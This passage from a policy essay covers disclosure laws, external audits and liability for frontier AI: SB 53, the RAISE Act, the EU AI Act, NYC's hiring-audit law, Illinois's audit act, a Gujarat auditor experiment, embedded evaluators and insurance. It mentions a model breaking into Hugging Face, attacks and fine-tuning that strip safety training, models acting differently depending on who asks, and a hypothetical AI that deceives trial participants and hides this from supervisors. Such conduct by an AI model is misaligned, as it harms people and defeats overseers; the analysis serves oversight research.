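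SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them shows that reporting to the authorities contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file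 a statement with the office to operate a frontier model in New York. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed and can add reporting requirements by regulation.

Both laws lost provisions before they were enacted. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections and doesn't require outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). An earlier draft of California's bill would have required audits from 2030 (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Congress may also override the states. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan discussion draft that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

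The two laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model evading control, or a model acting without meaningful supervision in a cyberattack or a serious crime. A hospital model that gave 60 patients the wrong dose over a year would not fit this definition. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. This is partly why developers arguably had no duty under state law to report the 2026 testing incidents.

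### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how they trained and tested it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers get some exemptions. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

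These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code sets deadlines for a first incident report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

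Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer that ignores a request or sends misleading answers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullest duties apply to | Models above 10²⁶ operations, revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Models that pose a systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
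| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage critical risks | No protections of its own | EU whistleblower directive |
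| Enforced by | State attorney general | State attorney general; the new office for filing failures | European Commission |

For a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion, California's highest fine for one violation is 0.005% of sales, compared with 3% in the EU. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than California's fine, but then the law's effect depends on whether the public hears about the violation.

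### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

American federal policy does not compel developers to disclose their safety tests. President Biden had ordered developers of powerful models to test them and share the results with the government, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a voluntary replacement, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to qualify. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) also quotes the White House as saying, "We are NOT conducting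 oversight of all new models."

Officials could learn more from 30 days with a model than from a published summary of its risks, but only if the developer gives them access. Craig McDonogh, the founder of a consultancy, argues in PPC Land (2026) that careful companies will take part while less careful ones will decline and face no consequences. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, by contrast, told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is clashing with, such as Anthropic.

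The Commission had to negotiate in much the same way before its own powers took effect. In spring 2026 it sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. PPC Land, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic said it needed permission from the US government. The two sides reached an agreement only on 1 June. The Commission can now demand access to models on the EU market, but the US government may still object to sharing them.

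### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of mandatory disclosure about AI. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

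For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in autumn 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices to applicants. Even among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers could not show that most employers were breaking the law, although these figures suggest it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, the law may require an audit from only one of them, depending on how their managers treat the score. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions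 said that the law did not apply to them. An employer without a published audit might have no scoring tool, have one that falls outside the definition, or be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. The fines for missing audits come to at most $547,500 a year, whereas an audit that showed unequal treatment could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more. This may be one reason the published results looked so good, with only nine of the 386 ratios below 0.8.

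The audits may also have made the tools look fairer than they were. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits and found that many left out applicants whose sex or race the employer did not know. Suppose that in the example above, another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and five advanced. If all 50 were women, the tool advanced 45 of 150 women, and the ratio was 0.6 rather than 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that the missing data could often hide a ratio below the usual limit.

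Enforcement was weak too. The city relied on complaints and received two in two years. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's auditors found at least 17, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports. Closer inspection would have caught more, even under a loosely drafted law. But according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. In those cases the city was relying on disclosure to identify the employers who were required to disclose.

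SB 53 should suffer less from this problem, because few companies can afford 10²⁶ operations and most of them are well known. But developers still decide whether a change to a model is substantial enough to need a new report, and whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether developers had no incidents or just reported none. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

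### Whether anyone reads the disclosures

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object to mandated disclosure more generally. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book, that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". They reviewed studies of disclosures to borrowers, patients and consumers, and found that the disclosures seldom informed people or improved their decisions. They blame the politics that produces such laws, the incentives of the companies that write the disclosures, and above all readers' limited ability to use them.

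Students looking for the audits required by Local Law 144 clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports the students found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

*Defending Disclosure*, a review of the book in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach because they ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. One is the American fat label, which reduced sales of the fattiest salad dressings once it became compulsory. A shopper can compare the numbers on two labels much more easily than a patient can assess a safety framework.

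The stronger reply for AI is that ordinary people do not need to read most of these documents, because regulators, journalists, researchers and rival developers can study them on everyone else's behalf. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber abilities as "high", and the group argued that the company's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model undermining human control. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous.

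The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its rating of the model. Under SB 53, departing from the framework can be illegal, when before it would only have broken a promise. But the group could not force OpenAI to hand over internal records, and only the attorney general can sue. The law is also weakened by letting each developer write the framework it must follow, since a vague or undemanding one is easier to comply with.

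The EU's code of practice gives outsiders less to read. Signatories send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, and need to publish summaries only where this helps assess or reduce systemic risks. Journalists and rivals can therefore do little to check compliance. The AI Office can question what it receives, as it did when it found OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents about the testing incidents insufficient.

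### Adding proofs to disclosures

Technical proofs could correct some of these faults with little effort. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often replaced an old bias audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers saved a copy, so they had to drop it from their study. If the law required each employer to enter a hash of every audit in a public log, an old audit could still disappear, but nobody could deny that it had existed or pass off an altered copy as the original.

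The same method would help settle which version of a safety framework applied when a developer released a model. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. A company could release a model on 1 March that breached its framework, loosen the framework on 5 March, and publish the new text on 31 March, claiming that the change dated from February. A log that accepted only one current version from each developer and recorded the date of entry would expose this, but only if the law treated the logged version as binding.

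Proofs could also make redactions easier to check. Both state laws let developers black out trade secrets and security details if they keep the full text for five years. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full text with the redacted version, so that a court could later check the original against the commitment. The commitment would not show whether the developer had good reason to redact, so someone with authority would still have to read the redacted passages.

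A summary of test results would be more useful if it included the hash of the tested model, so that customers could check whether they were getting the same model. But a trivial correction changes the hash as completely as a month of retraining does, so the hash cannot show whether a modification is "substantial" enough to require a new report.

Verification could also help decide who has to disclose. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model meets them. Chips that reliably counted operations would let outsiders check the 10²⁶-operation threshold without relying on the developer's figures, but such chips do not yet exist.

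Technology would have helped much less with Local Law 144's central problem, which is that whether the law applies depends on how much weight a manager gives to a hiring tool's score. An attested record could show that the tool gave an applicant 62 out of 100 and that the manager opened her file for 40 seconds before rejecting her, but not how much weight he gave the score. Someone would still have to question him, compare his answer with his other decisions and judge whether to believe it.

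New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports can start when a developer learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that a critical incident has occurred. A signed log could record the minute an alert reached the staff on duty and prevent the company from changing that time afterward, but it could not establish whether a reasonable person would have understood the alert.

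## External audit: access, independence and who pays

To find out whether a developer should have understood an alert sooner, someone has to ask the staff who were on duty. A regulator could do this after an incident, while an external auditor, a specialist from outside the company, can do it routinely.

### Signing a judgement

Suppose a developer has proved that its model gave dangerous drug advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test cases. An auditor reads the test and notices that it includes no children. One engineer tells her that the team dropped the children's cases because the answer key was unreliable, but another says it was because the model did badly on them. Neither reason appears in the minutes of the release meeting.

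The auditor has to decide whom to believe. She can ask for the dropped cases, have a pharmacist mark them, and judge whether the result is serious enough to report. She might then sign a qualified opinion that the claim holds only for adults. A proof that the original score was correct could not have prompted anyone to ask about children.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to study how a company makes decisions, partly because this shows how far to trust the company's other evidence. For example, a document is weaker evidence if its writer's bonus depended on a release date. They also think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

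Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than an auditor with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

### Levels of access

The first four levels in this table come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), and the last comes from Chiodo.

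| Access | What the auditor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send questions and read the answers | Ask for 3,000 drug doses |
| Some internals (grey-box) | See, for example, how likely the model was to choose each word | Find that it nearly gave ten times the right dose |
| All internals (white-box) | Examine the weights and internal activity, and retrain the model | Test whether a little retraining removes its refusals |
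| Documents and data (outside-the-box) | Study how the developer built and tested the model | Find that the training data included few children |
| People | Question the staff | Ask why the team dropped some cases |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible question, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks dangerous answers, an auditor who can only send questions cannot tell whether the model itself is safe. A hospital that installed the model without the filter could then receive dangerous answers that the audit never detected.

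Access to the weights makes it easier to search for failures. The auditor can calculate how small changes to a question would alter the model's internal activity, and use this to search for a question that makes the model fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were closed models, by working them out on an open model first. An auditor with the weights can also retrain the model, as someone who stole the weights might. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training.

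Internal access can also provide better evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, she can only collect answers that show no pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, she can test whether a classifier can use that activity to predict if the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If it cannot, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The same method might help with models that behave differently depending on who is asking, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques are imperfect.

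*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to queries. It calls query access the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers are concrete evidence of how the system behaves. Queries also work on any kind of model and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because queries may be enough to check a narrow claim about drug doses but not a claim that a model has no hidden abilities.

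Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's machines without letting them copy the weights, or having them work in a secure room at the company. They also point out that developers regularly recruit one another's researchers, so employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

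### Four levels of assurance

Even full access to one model may tell an auditor little about the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined and wrong about the overall risk, for example because a riskier version is running elsewhere. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
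|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months | Internal documents, interviews, some access to internals | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Access to all models, constant monitoring, records of computing use | Tampered monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
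| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Attested hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommended AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 for the most advanced.

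AAL-1 is a low standard, since the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. AAL-4 makes the most use of cryptography and attested hardware, and also the most use of people. Several separately chosen teams would interview staff and inspect buildings at short notice, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits might support a treaty between the United States and China, and expect them to need government involvement.

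### The Illinois audit law

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the requirement to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. California and New York use the same thresholds for their fullest duties. From 1 January 2028, these companies must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days before the requirement begins.

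The auditor checks whether the company has published and followed a safety framework, published the required risk summaries for new models, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not have to cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a separate section of the act.

The company must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary, including the full text of documents it has published with redactions. It can require the auditor to read these documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

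The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and the state also receives the redacted copy. The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a court could probably order it to produce the redacted passages.

As in California, each company writes its own framework, but the auditor's assessment of its internal controls might still embarrass one that promised little.

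Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, an AAL-2 audit could cost more than the highest fine for skipping one. Most developers will probably still comply, because there are few of them and everyone would notice a missing report. Missing reports were harder to notice under New York City's hiring law because nobody knew which employers it covered.

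Congress has not passed an audit requirement, and proposals such as the FRONTIER Act are still bills. Illinois would let a developer comply with a designated federal law or standard instead of the state's rules, but only if that law or standard required audits at least roughly as strict. The discussion draft from June would suspend some state AI rules, and a federal law that did this might remove the Illinois audit without replacing it.

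### Finding enough auditors

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Accountants share standards for checking a company's books, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that were detailed enough to use.

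There are also few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, had between 21 and 50 employees. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which would make the shortage worse.

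The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to be independent. In other fields, a common rule of thumb is that an auditor should not get more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each.

The law allows about 18 months between its signing and the first audits, and the prospect of guaranteed work should attract new firms. If legislators waited for a mature profession before requiring audits, they might wait a long time, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. But the early audits may vary greatly in quality. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for auditors of company accounts after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts.

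### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To prevent cheating, the state made auditors get a new certificate every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could withdraw their certificate for a false report.

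The rules did not work well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

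- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

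An auditor who invented results at ten plants therefore had about an 89% chance that engineers would recheck at least one of them.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. Many reported readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people.

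The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the drop. Honest reports put those plants at the greatest risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

The experiment tested all four parts together, so it does not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. In each year, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, and the new system made no clear difference to that share.

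### Who should pay AI auditors?

The Illinois act shares the central feature of Gujarat's old system, which is that the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. The act bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules would stop the crudest kind of bribery. But an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did.

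Brundage and colleagues suggest several other ways to fund audits, including a levy on developers, a pool run by a regulator, and payment by insurers or large customers. They think it is too early to recommend one, but at AAL-3 they would not let the developer pay its auditor directly. Cost should not be the obstacle, since a $5 million audit is 0.025% of sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year. The Illinois General Assembly already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act, so legislators could collect auditors' fees in the same way.

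Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and perhaps as few auditors able to examine them. A developer might reasonably object to an auditor who had just spent a year working inside its main rival. A regulator could instead choose the auditor from a short list and let the developer object if it gives reasons.

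Rewards for accuracy would also suit only part of an AI audit. Engineers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and compare the numbers. But two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company takes safety warnings seriously, and paying them to agree could teach them to say whatever they expect the next auditor to say.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies so that outsiders could confirm the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, give them about as much access as its own risk staff, and let them publish what they found.

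Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for embedding evaluators. Outside testers have usually seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. The model that broke into Hugging Face was at a much earlier stage, so a test just before release could not have prevented the breach. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

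Chiodo told Krywko that the proposal was "extremely naive". He agrees that auditors need to talk to staff, but fears that auditors who have a desk in the office and go for drinks with the team on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

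They also object that Anthropic can remove legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive passages from the evaluators' reports. Amodei promised that the company would not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards doubts that the line will be so clear, and expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. An evaluator might find, for example, that a safeguard fails against a particular attack. Publishing the details could help attackers, but removing them would also spare the company embarrassment.

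The first arrangement has stronger safeguards than the critics might have expected. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the terms. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with its own risk team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic can ask for redactions in certain categories but cannot veto a report.

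The payment arrangements therefore avoid Gujarat's main problem, but Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic, even if it receives no fee.

Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm, raises more doubts about independence. The announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it has other commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. The announcement acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them.

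Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Their access is similar, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to act on them.

Other developers may choose weaker arrangements. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside assessment, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define independence, specify who is qualified or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding auditor with full access, another could hire the firm that designed its safeguards to check only a few of them, and both could say they had kept the promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her reading of the accord is correct.

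### What attestation could do for auditors

Attested hardware could take over some of an auditor's routine work. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to compare patterns in the answers of the audited model and the public one to confirm that the two models are the same. A signed hash from the machines that serve customers would confirm this faster and with less doubt. Auditors would also rerun a sample of the company's own safety tests to check that it had reported the results honestly. If the tests had run in an enclave, as in the attestable audits described earlier, auditors could check the signatures instead and use the time saved to investigate new questions.

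Attestation could also show when an audit is out of date. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the conditions behind them change. Hardware could report any change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions, and a notice on the developer's website could update automatically. Someone would still have to decide which changes matter, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no agreement on this yet.

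The most promising use of technical verification may be to check the auditors. In Gujarat, the engineers who rechecked pollution audits had to visit each plant soon after the auditor did, because its pollution varied from day to day. A model fixed by a cryptographic commitment does not change, so a public body could keep the auditor's questions and rerun a random fifth of them in a secure enclave a year later, without giving anyone a copy of the weights. An auditor who had invented a result, or never run the test, would risk exposure much as Gujarat's auditors did.

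Rechecks of this kind would not reveal that an auditor had chosen easy questions, accepted a manager's excuse or agreed to leave a risky project out of the report. The nearest equivalent to rechecking a measurement in those cases is having someone else interview the same staff. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues call for several audit teams independent of one another, which would be expensive and would occupy more of the few qualified people.

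## Liability: who pays when a verified system does harm

Even a good audit misses some faults, and it cannot help a patient whom an AI system has already given three times the correct dose. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or failed to prevent, can get that patient compensated. It also gives developers a reason to be careful without a regulator having to specify the precautions. A developer that expects to pay for overdoses can choose among more testing, a filter on extreme doses and a later release, and it probably knows better than any official which would work.

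Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, points out in a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability also protects people who never bought the product and so have no power as customers. But they have to sue in a public court, so liability is an alternative to regulatory agencies that still depends on the state.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. The patient might have to show that competent developers run a certain test, that this one skipped it, and that the test would have caught the error. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, a Noema magazine essay, Weil argues that courts judge care too narrowly. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably not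 ask whether it was reasonable to release a model that nobody fully understands. A developer that ran the standard tests would usually escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were likely to fail.

Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. American law applies this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI the same way.

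*Product liability* makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The victim does not have to prove carelessness but does have to prove a defect, which in America can be much like proving carelessness. Since an influential restatement of the law appeared in 1998, many courts have judged a design by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer alternative. Software makers have mostly avoided such cases, but Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that AI may change that.

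### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a firm spends x on care, and p(x) is the chance that it causes a harm and a court holds it liable. The harm costs H and the firm has assets A. It cannot pay more than it has, so it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

Suppose a firm with $1 billion could cause $10 billion of harm, and a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is well worth buying, because it reduces the expected harm from $100 million to $50 million. But the firm can pay at most $1 billion, so if victims always win, its own expected payment falls only from $10 million to $5 million. The firm doesn't buy the safeguard, because it would spend $20 million to save $5 million.

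Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the example already assumes that the firm always pays. The firm also has no financial reason to care whether the harm is $10 billion or $100 billion. The richest developers have far more than $1 billion, but Weil argues that an accident killing a million people would bankrupt any of them and exhaust any plausible insurance.

A struggling company may be unable to pay for even much smaller harms. Families have sued Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, over the deaths of underage users.

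When a company facing such claims goes bankrupt, people with unpaid claims must share what is left with other creditors. In American bankruptcies, secured lenders are usually paid first. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take a business free of most old claims, so a product can remain in use after the people it harmed have lost their chance of compensation.

### Damages for near-misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Developers would owe ordinary compensation under strict liability, plus punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss) when a smaller accident shows that they were running a much larger risk.

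In his example, an AI system is running a trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each. The court finds that deploying this system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

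The extra award is 200 times the compensation. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be constitutional. Weil acknowledges both obstacles but notes that some precedents allow high multiples. A legislature could drop the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit.

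The 0.2% estimate is also hard to defend. The award would fall to $200 million if the jury chose 0.02%, and rise to $20 billion if it chose 2%. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk rests on such an estimate, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, since a regulator has to guess earlier and with less evidence. But a regulator can act on a rough guess by requiring a safeguard, whereas the jury has to turn its guess into a sum of money.

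The proposal also depends on how often accidents of this kind happen. If there are 500 near-misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, awards of $2 billion each add up to the full cost. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which few companies could pay. An AI system that waited for its best opportunity might produce no near-misses.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. He therefore proposes that the formula give heavy weight to how closely an accident is connected to the large risk, so that developers gain most by preventing the failures that could also lead to catastrophe.

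### Compulsory insurance

The firm with $1 billion could not pay a $2 billion award either. Weil would therefore require developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous abilities. An insurer with its own money at stake might also restrain a developer that was too optimistic about its model.

Suppose the firm in the earlier example has to insure the $9 billion it could not pay itself. A fair premium is 1% of that, or $90 million, and the safeguard cuts it to $45 million. The safeguard also cuts the firm's own expected payment by $5 million. It now saves the firm $50 million in total, the same as it saves everyone else, so the firm buys it.

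This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is running. Otherwise it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and the firm again saves $5 million. Attested hardware could help by reporting to the insurer every day that the safeguard's code was loaded on the machines serving customers. The insurer can insist on these reports by refusing cover to developers that will not provide them.

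Compulsory insurance brings back some of the regulation that liability was supposed to avoid. Someone has to estimate the most harm each model could do and decide how much cover to require. Weil calls the result "a bit of a hybrid". A developer that could neither buy cover nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release its model, so insurers would in effect be granting licences. Some American insurers have already tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If they all refused to cover a certain kind of model, the insurance requirement would effectively ban it without a vote by any legislature.

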